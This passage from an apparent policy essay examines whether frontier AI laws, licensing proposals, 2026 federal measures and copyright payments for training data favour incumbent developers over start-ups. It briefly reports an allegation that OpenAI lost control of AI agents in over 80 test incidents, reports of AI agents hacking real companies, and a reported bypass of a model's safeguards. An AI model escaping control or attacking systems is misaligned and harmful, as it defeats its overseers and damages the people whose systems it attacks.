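OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names both among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold because of their older businesses, and both train models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. SpaceXAI is very likely covered too. Judging which developers meet the compute threshold takes some guesswork, because they rarely publish how many operations they used. From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered large frontier developers, which should be the first official record of who is covered.

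The revenue threshold can exclude well-funded companies. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has not sold anything is a small developer under all three state laws, although it could easily pay for a safety framework. California's legislature seems to have foreseen this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to check each year whether the "large" category still captures "well-resourced" developers.

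A successful entrant may also soon cross the $500 million line. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, or about 24% a month. At that pace, a company would grow from $100 million to $500 million in under eight months. It would have some extra time because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, and Illinois allows a newly large developer at least 90 days before its first audit duty begins. The exemption is therefore temporary for the companies most likely to challenge the leaders, but it is still useful because they can put off writing the framework until they have the revenue to pay for it.

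### Falling training costs

One objection to compute thresholds is that they go out of date. Suppose the next generation of chips sustains 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. The same 10²⁶ operations would then cost about $56 million instead of $139 million. As prices keep falling, the threshold will cover smaller companies, not just the industry's giants.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

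It is hard to answer both complaints with the same rule. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a floor that rose with inflation, so equally capable models would have fallen outside the law as training became cheaper. That would have protected entrants, but a model that was dangerous at $110 million is no safer when someone else can train it for $60 million. SB 53 still covers such a model, and its revenue threshold spares a small developer the heavier duties. This seems the better compromise, since remaining covered places very little burden on a small developer.

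California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and officials in New York and Illinois will make recommendations from 2028 and 2029. These officials can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency move the compute threshold itself. Legislators who want thresholds to keep up with the technology may have to delegate that power again and accept that companies will lobby the agency.

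### Companies that modify a covered model

A start-up that adapts a frontier model might worry that it will inherit the duties of the company that trained it, and the wording of the laws gives that worry some basis. Under all three state laws, the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). If someone publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and a start-up spends $1 million fine-tuning it, the resulting model is above the threshold.

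California and New York deal with this by basing their definitions of a frontier developer on how much compute the person "has used, or intends to use". The start-up has used very little, so it should not qualify. The Illinois bill has a looser definition, a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court would most likely read this the same way, but copying California's wording would have been easy.

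Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks. This spared start-ups that duty, but it gave the original developer a reason not to publish the model. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as went into the original.

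The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act defined distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the final version dropped this. So a start-up that distils a leading model with little compute of its own now falls outside the Act. According to Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if a third party has modified a model, the original developer's incident report may explain the limits of what the developer knows.

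### Vague duties

Legal uncertainty favours companies with large legal departments, and some of it comes from poor drafting. SB 1047 defined "derivatives" of a covered model to include copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, the definition excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, the kind a start-up is most likely to make. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

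A more serious problem was SB 1047's standard of "reasonable care". In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court could have considered how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The established laboratories' practices would have become a benchmark for everyone else. If something went wrong, an entrant with a cheaper approach to safety might have had to prove in court that it was good enough. A safety law can protect incumbents in this way even if nobody planned it.

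Hochul similarly complained that the first RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments met her objection by aligning the Act with California's law. Under the present laws, a developer is judged mainly against its own published framework, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not count as misleading. Large developers must still describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", which leaves some pressure to imitate the leaders.

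New York's new office can add reporting requirements by rule, and it is not yet clear how far it will go. The definitions also leave unclear whether compute used to generate artificial training data counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold. A company near the threshold will need legal advice on this, but one at a hundredth of it will not.

### Differing state laws

Lawyers disagree about how much the three state laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and, taken together, a national standard in practice.

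The texts support the second view, at least for now. All three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and almost identical definitions of catastrophic risk, and one model report would satisfy all of them. The main differences are that New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days and require large developers to register, and that Illinois alone requires audits. A company can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point, and the extra work falls almost entirely on large developers.

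The objection is stronger as a prediction. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that some states were legislating more, six months after the president had warned them not to. If twenty states each added one requirement, the combined cost would weigh most on a company just above the revenue threshold. Anthropic prefers a single federal standard, and all three laws leave some room for one. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole Act if that rule also requires independent audits.

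### Duties passed on by contract

A start-up that the law exempts could still face the law's requirements through its supplier, since a large developer might require customers to keep records, report misuse quickly or accept liability for accidents. SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by voiding any contract term that shifted liability for the developer's own violations to users of its products. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

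Developers have less to pass on to customers under SB 53, though, because they must publish their own frameworks and assessments, and a customer can't do this for them. A developer could reasonably ask customers for information about incidents, and it would have commercial reasons to restrict dangerous uses even without a law. A customer that dislikes the terms can also switch suppliers, as long as there are enough of them. Legislators could still copy SB 1047's clause into the newer laws with almost no loss of safety, since it leaves the liability with the company best placed to prevent the harm.

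### How much entry a disclosure duty can prevent

Without these laws, a company that wanted to train a frontier model would still need to raise about $100 million for compute and compete with the leading laboratories for staff. The laws don't keep out a company that can't raise the money, and a seven-item report is unlikely to deter one that can. Vipra and Korinek described the pressures towards concentration in 2023, before any of these rules applied, so the rules cannot have created those pressures.

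The market's concentration depends on what one counts. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that AI was "vibrant and competitive" and that overregulation was the main threat to it. He is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. His best evidence is that 11 developers worldwide produced GPT-4-level models in 2024. He also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of more than 20 models trained at GPT-4's scale, roughly the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

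These figures show that many companies can reach the level OpenAI had reached in March 2023. They don't show that many can reach the current frontier, and they don't measure market share. They also don't show any harm from regulation, since American frontier developers had no such state law to comply with in 2024. Chilson himself says that models have "significant returns to scale" and that companies must keep investing heavily to stay competitive.

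Amodei draws a different conclusion from similar facts. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly because models have been observed to improve predictably with more compute and data (the scaling laws). He adds that publishing model weights helps only somewhat, because power then shifts to whoever owns the most chips. This view is convenient for the head of a leading laboratory, since it blames neither his company nor the laws it supported. But the accounts of costs by Chilson and by Vipra and Korinek also support it.

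The state laws therefore seem to prevent very little entry today. This could change if the cost of 10²⁶ operations falls to a few million dollars and legislators leave that threshold unchanged, or if they add duties for developers below the revenue threshold. The AI Act could already be deterring some entry, because its thresholds are lower.

A law that requires so little may also achieve little. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It was published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours free markets. However, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The California complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in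 which it lost control of AI agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI may not have had to report most of them to the state.

The lead legislators behind the three state laws want more than the laws require. On 3 September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking real companies, they published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate among themselves and third parties could verify. They wrote that coordinated efforts of this kind were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, though these efforts were not meant to replace government action. The laws define a frontier developer precisely, but the statement doesn't define a frontier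 laboratory, so it is unclear whether a start-up that has just trained its first large model would be included in the negotiations.

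## Licences and government approval before release

The state laws let a developer publish its paperwork and release its model on the same day. Under an approval licence, the developer would have to wait for the government's decision and could be refused. Critics who call AI regulation protectionist have a stronger case against licensing than against disclosure laws, because licensing has kept newcomers out of other industries.

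### How an approval licence works

The designers of a licensing system have to decide who must apply, what the tests cover, who runs them, how long an answer may take and what a refusal means. An established developer could gain from each decision.

A revenue threshold exempts newcomers, but a threshold based on a model's measured abilities applies to a start-up as soon as its first model performs as well as the leaders'. If the licence belongs to the company rather than the model, an incumbent can release its next model under the licence it already has, while a newcomer can't release its first model until it gets one.

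Applicants usually pay a fee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year to review a new drug supported by clinical data, a small expense for a very large company. But the FDA waives the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees, and an AI regulator could do the same.

The tests are harder to get right. There is no agreed method for showing that a frontier model is safe, so a new regulator would probably start from what the leading laboratories already do. A newcomer that trains its models differently would have to persuade the regulator to accept a different kind of evidence before it could release anything. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard carried a milder version of this risk. Legislators do seem to follow industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest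 state AI bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

A government laboratory, private auditors or an industry-funded body could run the tests. Private auditors would earn most of their fees from the largest developers, so they would have a commercial reason to treat those developers quickly and leniently. They would have much less reason to do the same for a start-up that may hire them only once.

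Delay could do more damage than any fee. If testers can handle two models a month and developers submit three, the backlog grows by one a month. A company that applies after a year has twelve models ahead of it and waits six months. A start-up with $30 million that spends $5 million a month would run out of money just as its turn came. An incumbent waits as long, but it has income from its previous model, which keeps customers for longer because the newcomer's product is delayed. However, incumbents release models more often, so they would also join the queue more often. More testers would shorten the wait. After Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992, on condition that it aimed to meet review deadlines, its review time for a typical drug fell sharply.

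A refusal hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten. When the criteria are vague, the outcome depends on officials' judgement, which favours applicants that can get a meeting with them.

### The debate of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He said the rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects, and repeated this on social media within days.

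At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured regulating particular uses of AI and doubted the need for a new agency. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, backed licences both for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Of the three companies' positions, Microsoft's most obviously served its own commercial interests, because very few companies own data centres of that size.

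The academic case followed in July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly to other people. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what the industry was doing, and some means of enforcement, which could go as far as licences for releasing or developing a model. They thought licences would be excessive for the models of 2023, and justified only if the danger became severe and lighter rules looked inadequate. They also warned about regulatory capture. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which made the proposal easy for critics to attack, but a company hoping to use licences to shut out competitors would be unlikely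 to recommend holding them back.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already objected in June that licences could not work for long, because the cost of training a given model keeps falling. They also said that relying on a few approved models would be dangerous, since a single flaw would affect everyone. In response to the July paper, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that any regime strong enough to stop dangerous models from spreading would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, which might abuse it. In October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

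The point about falling costs has held up well. In July, Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes an American licence less useful for safety, but also less useful to incumbents, because their strongest foreign rivals can avoid it. Incumbents would gain more if the law also barred unapproved foreign models from the American market.

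Altman had changed his position by May 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how much a heavy-handed system of prior approval would harm the United States in the AI race, Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz's question was leading, and the administration had become hostile to regulation. Even so, OpenAI was much larger than in 2023 and had more market share to protect, so if it had wanted licensing to shut out rivals, it had more reason to ask for it in 2025.

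### The proposals of Amodei and Hassabis

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wrote that he had not wanted binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because legislators could not yet tell which risks to target. He believed they now could, citing mainly the ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in computer systems. He wanted an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

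The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test covers a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which the state laws do not. Miller's ten-person start-up would be far below every threshold.

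The framework is also milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under the framework, developers test their own models and publish the results, and they don't need permission before each release. They also issue risk reports at least every six months, which an outside evaluator reviews. The agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use. It can act if, for example, a report is missing, the evaluator had too little access, or the assessments find a significant risk of catastrophe.

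Anthropic's suggested safeguards address several ways a licence can favour incumbents. The agency might have to go to court for its remedies, could not act on its own opinion of a risk, and would hold equally capable models to the same standard. It could also assign evaluators at random to stop developers from shopping for the most generous one. However, one clause slightly favours established companies. A developer must publish a new system card, which summarises a model's safety tests, if the model is materially more capable in a risk area than the developer's previous releases, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A challenger reaching a dangerous level of capability for the first time must therefore publish a card, while an incumbent already selling a model at that level can add another without a new one.

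*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Sacks's reply in August. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which would not accept the same limits. Queues are a real danger of licensing, but this objection applies better to Amodei's aviation comparison than to Anthropic's text. It is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic wants to eliminate its competitors, because smaller companies would gain if only companies above the thresholds had to queue.

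Kahn replied to Sacks that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI does, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He borrowed the sandwich shop comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He conceded that large chains probably comply more easily. But the example makes licensing AI look easier than it would be, because a health inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like and can check one in an afternoon.

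Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a rival plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July after briefing the Trump administration. He modelled his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. Independent members would hold a majority on the watchdog's board, alongside representatives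 of industry, government and open source.

Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and Sacks said it had merit and was better than direct government regulation, so his jibe about the DMV was not aimed at Hassabis. But Hassabis's plan could be the harder of the two for a newcomer. The published accounts of it mention no revenue threshold, so a start-up whose first model reached the frontier would eventually need a pass from a body that its largest competitors fund and help to run. Sacks seems to care more about who regulates than about which companies the rules might shut out.

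FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has often accused it of serving the brokerages that pay its bills, and that its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that at least 13 firms deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers, but FINRA applied it to none of them in the label's first year. These critics mostly allege leniency, which doesn't keep entrants out if it applies to every firm but gives large firms a cost advantage if it applies only to them. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and about 3,300 by 2023, although mergers and cheap online trading could explain much of that decline.

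Eight days before Anthropic's framework appeared, OpenAI had proposed something weaker than either plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that policymakers would have to build most of what the scheme needed. All three companies wanted outside testing and a single national system, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Agreement among the leading companies is grounds for suspicion, for the reasons Stigler gave, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to block a release, the question that matters most for both safety and competition.

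### What the US government did in 2026

The administration began with voluntary testing. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said the president delayed signing it after industry and Sacks objected.

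The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, cut the government's access period to 30 days and made access voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licences.

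The order is voluntary, so it can't keep anyone out of the market by itself, but two of its features could still favour companies with good connections. Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether a model crosses it. The trusted partners also get a powerful model before their competitors do, which would be valuable to a company that sells security software.

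On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI firms, received a government directive that barred every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used its national security powers over exports, Kahn (2026) reported. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind.

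According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the concern, but Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the risk justified the order.

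The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, it had restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cybersecurity firms the week before, and it withdrew the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security problems. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exporting the models no longer needed a licence. For 18 days, the United States had required an approval licence for two models, without published tests or a deadline.

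The episode is evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which Anthropic writes the rules and the state enforces them on its rivals. But it does not show that licensing is safe for small companies. Anthropic had annualised revenue of $47 billion in May and older models still on sale, and its executives could negotiate with the Commerce Department for two and a half weeks. A start-up with one model and no contacts in Washington might not have survived that long. The order also helped Anthropic's largest competitors, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market and, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. Axios reports that OpenAI then agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid similar treatment.

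Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on 4 August that only selected companies would know the details of the new process for vetting models. Of the federal measures of 2026, this secrecy comes closest to an entry barrier, because a company outside the selected group can't prepare for a test it has never seen.

Senators discussed going further. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposal that would legally require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary ask for proof. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks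 stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act is more modest. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to give the government access to covered models but would not need approval to release them. At the start of October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's in the Senate.

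On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcement.

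The accord is a promise by five large developers and a chip maker, so it puts no burden on anyone else. According to the accord, though, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", and a newcomer would then face rules that its competitors had written for themselves. Two weeks before the accord, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set the standards. The coalition expects industry rules to be too weak, while a critic worried about start-ups would object that the rules might suit only large companies.

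| Proposal or measure | Who submits models | Who tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developers above a capability threshold | New agency and independent auditors | Yes, through the licence |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Volunteers | Federal government, by a classified test | No |
| Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above compute and revenue or spending thresholds | The developer and outside evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Yes, for listed violations |
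| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic only | Commerce Department, with no published test | Yes, used for 18 days |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Developers of any frontier-class model | Industry-funded body | Not at first |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Developers of models with specified capabilities | Federal government | No |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The companies that signed | Auditors that work with those companies | No |

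### Gates on a market and gates on a product

Some licences control entry to a market, and the regulator considers whether customers need another supplier. A regulator granting a safety licence does not consider how many companies already sell the product. American airlines needed both kinds until 1978, from separate agencies, so they offer an unusually clear comparison.

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes between states. An applicant had to show that the public needed the service, and established airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. Stephen Breyer, who led a Senate inquiry into the board in the 1970s, found that it had granted none of the 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974. Airlines that flew only within California did not need the board's permission, and a flight from Los Angeles to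 San Francisco cost about half as much as one from Boston to Washington, a similar distance.

Congress removed the controls on airline routes in 1978 and kept the FAA's safety certification. New airlines entered and accident rates went on falling. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the research in 1992 and found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. Aircraft were improving anyway, which could have hidden a small decline in safety, but the limits on entry do not seem to have made flying much safer.

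None of the 2026 AI proposals would make approval depend on whether the market needs another developer, so the airline board is a poor guide to their effects. Anyone who cites it against Amodei has to explain how a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons would become a test of whether its maker should be allowed into the market. That could happen if officials had wide discretion, as they had over Fable 5, or if the licence were for the company rather than the model, as in Altman's proposal.

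Bank charters combine the two kinds of gate, since regulators look at a new bank's capital and managers as well as the needs of the community. Investors founded more than 100 American banks a year between 1990 and 2008 but only a handful a year just after the financial crisis. Rules also became stricter in that period, but Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three quarters of the fall would have happened without any new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable. Both worked for a bank regulator, but any count of new AI companies after a rule takes effect would need the same caution, as the GDPR app figures did.

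Drug approval restricts only the product, yet it still favoured large firms. After 1962, American companies had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the preceding decade to about 16 a year afterwards. Some of that decline had other causes, since Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that research productivity also fell in Britain, about threefold, compared with sixfold in the United States. In a later study, Thomas found that the rules severely damaged the research of small American firms, while the largest gained more from weaker competition than they lost in productivity. This is the best evidence that a rule genuinely meant for safety can benefit incumbents.

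The damage was not permanent. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with annual revenue below $500 million accounted for more than 70% of drugs in the last stage of clinical trials. That figure overstates how much they compete with large firms, because many of them license their drugs to a large firm or sell themselves to one. Requiring approval has also prevented serious harm. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, and the United States had fewer than 20 recorded cases of the birth defects that affected about 10,000 children elsewhere.

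Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, about ninety times the 30 days in the executive order and in Hassabis's plan. But drugs stay on sale much longer than AI models do. Seven and a half years is 38% of a 20-year patent. If a frontier model stays competitive for one year, a 30-day wait takes up 8% of its useful life, and the 90 days in the draft order would have taken up 25%. So the difference between 30 and 90 days matters a great deal, particularly to a company with only one model to sell.

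Amodei's comparison comes from aircraft manufacturing, where Boeing and Airbus build almost all large airliners. Certification is probably not the main reason. The Canadian company Bombardier got a new airliner, the C Series, certified in 2015, but the cost of developing it had nearly ruined the company. Boeing then sought protection from the already certified aircraft under US trade law, and the Commerce Department announced duties of almost 300%. A trade commission rejected the duties in January 2018, but by then Bombardier had agreed to give Airbus control of the programme.

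Boeing benefited from the safety system too. Regulators approved its 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate, which let the company meet older standards for parts it had not changed, an advantage that a maker with a new design would not have had. The FAA also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that let established developers update an approved model based on the old approval, or grade their own safety tests, would risk giving them the same advantage over newcomers and missing the dangers it was meant to find.

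## Whether paying for training data shuts out small developers

A copyright licence is permission from a private rights holder to use a work, usually for payment. The rights holder may turn anyone away and charge each customer a different price, whereas an agency that grants approval licences can charge every applicant the same fee, and a court can make it explain a refusal. A developer that needed a copyright licence for everything its model learns from would have to find and reach agreement with millions of rights holders.

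Whether American law requires developers to pay for training data depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. In August 2023 the US Copyright Office asked for views on how the doctrine applies to AI and received more than ten thousand comments. Several commenters warned that compulsory payment would leave only the richest firms in the industry.

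### The case for free training data

a16z (2023), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, gave the Office the strongest version. A language model needs text that is both vast and varied, the firm wrote, so deals with a few big publishers would cover only a little of it. Much of the rest, such as blog posts and customer reviews, belongs to people whom a developer can't realistically find or bargain with. A company worth billions might manage to pay anyway, but smaller start-ups would "be shut out of the development race entirely".

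The firm also rejected a statutory licence, under which the law grants permission and fixes the price. It wrote that any payment that was more than negligible for each owner would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Much of the money would never reach an owner, because officials already struggled to match royalties to owners for about 25 million musical works, and a model learns from billions of works.

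An estimate that paying for training data would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year doesn't show that payment protects incumbents. No AI company could have paid that much in 2023, so the charge would have shut out incumbents too. Payment protects incumbents only if they can afford it and their challengers can't, which depends on the price. Ten billion works would cost $100 million at one cent each and $100 billion at $10 each.

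Engine (2023), an advocacy group for start-ups, said that the average start-up that has raised its first outside money has about $55,000 a month for everything, including salaries. Engine also cited a 2009 estimate by the law professor Matthew Sag of what Google would have spent if it had asked permission before scanning books. About 8.4 million titles might still have been in copyright. At $200 a title to identify the owner and negotiate, clearing them would have cost $1.7 billion before any royalties, while the start-up's whole monthly budget would clear 275 titles.

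But a company with $660,000 a year couldn't afford to train a large model even if the data were free. The computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $139 million, by the earlier estimate. Such a company adapts or rents someone else's model, so copyright payments would affect it mainly by raising its supplier's price. The argument matters more for firms that train their own models, either at great expense or on a small scale for one specialised use.

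Carrier and Slater (2025) argued in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that copyright lawsuits would strengthen the largest technology companies, contrary to the hopes of some people who support the suits. Google and Meta need fewer copyright licences than anyone else, because their terms of service already let them train on what users post to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, each of which has more than a billion users. A newcomer would have to buy comparable rights. The fees would go mostly to large owners, such as Universal Music Group, which has the publishing rights to over 5 million songs, and Getty Images, which claims 625 million items. The market would then consist of a few powerful sellers and a few powerful buyers.

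The point about user data is the strongest part of this argument, because here the large firm pays less for training data and also spreads the cost over more customers.

Carrier and Slater add that individual creators would gain little. If Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had paid its entire value of about $1 billion to the owners of the 2 billion images used in training, they would have received a one-time payment of 50 cents per image. This is a reason to doubt that copyright payments would support artists, but it is weak evidence about whether those payments would keep developers out.

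In 2023 the investment firm a16z called direct licensing for training impossible. By 2026 it was making a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Writing for the firm in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) said that developers should not bypass paywalls, and he welcomed deals for private archives and for the right to reproduce articles in a chatbot's answers. He objected to making developers pay to learn from pages that anyone can read, and to websites using their terms of service to forbid what copyright allows. He argued that these barriers hurt start-ups most because they can't negotiate special agreements with powerful publishers.

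### The replies

Rights holders answer that data is an input like any other, and few people think Nvidia should give away chips so that more firms can enter the market. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from Stability AI in 2023 over its view that training is fair use, has often said that developers spend heavily on engineers and chips and expect only the data for free.

Paying for training data is only partly like paying for chips. Two companies can't use the same chip at the same moment, but any number can learn from the same article, so charging for it keeps out some users who would have deprived nobody. The reason to charge is that writers and publishers might otherwise produce less. How much less depends on the market for writing, and neither side answers that question in its comments on start-ups.

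The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, told the Office that small royalties per work don't justify paying nothing, and that payments would strengthen competition because they would reach individuals as well as companies. As evidence that licensing is practical, it cited a standard label in image files that lets owners offer a data-mining licence in a form software can read. The label would help a start-up building an image generator if enough owners filled it in, but it wouldn't help with licensing anonymous web text.

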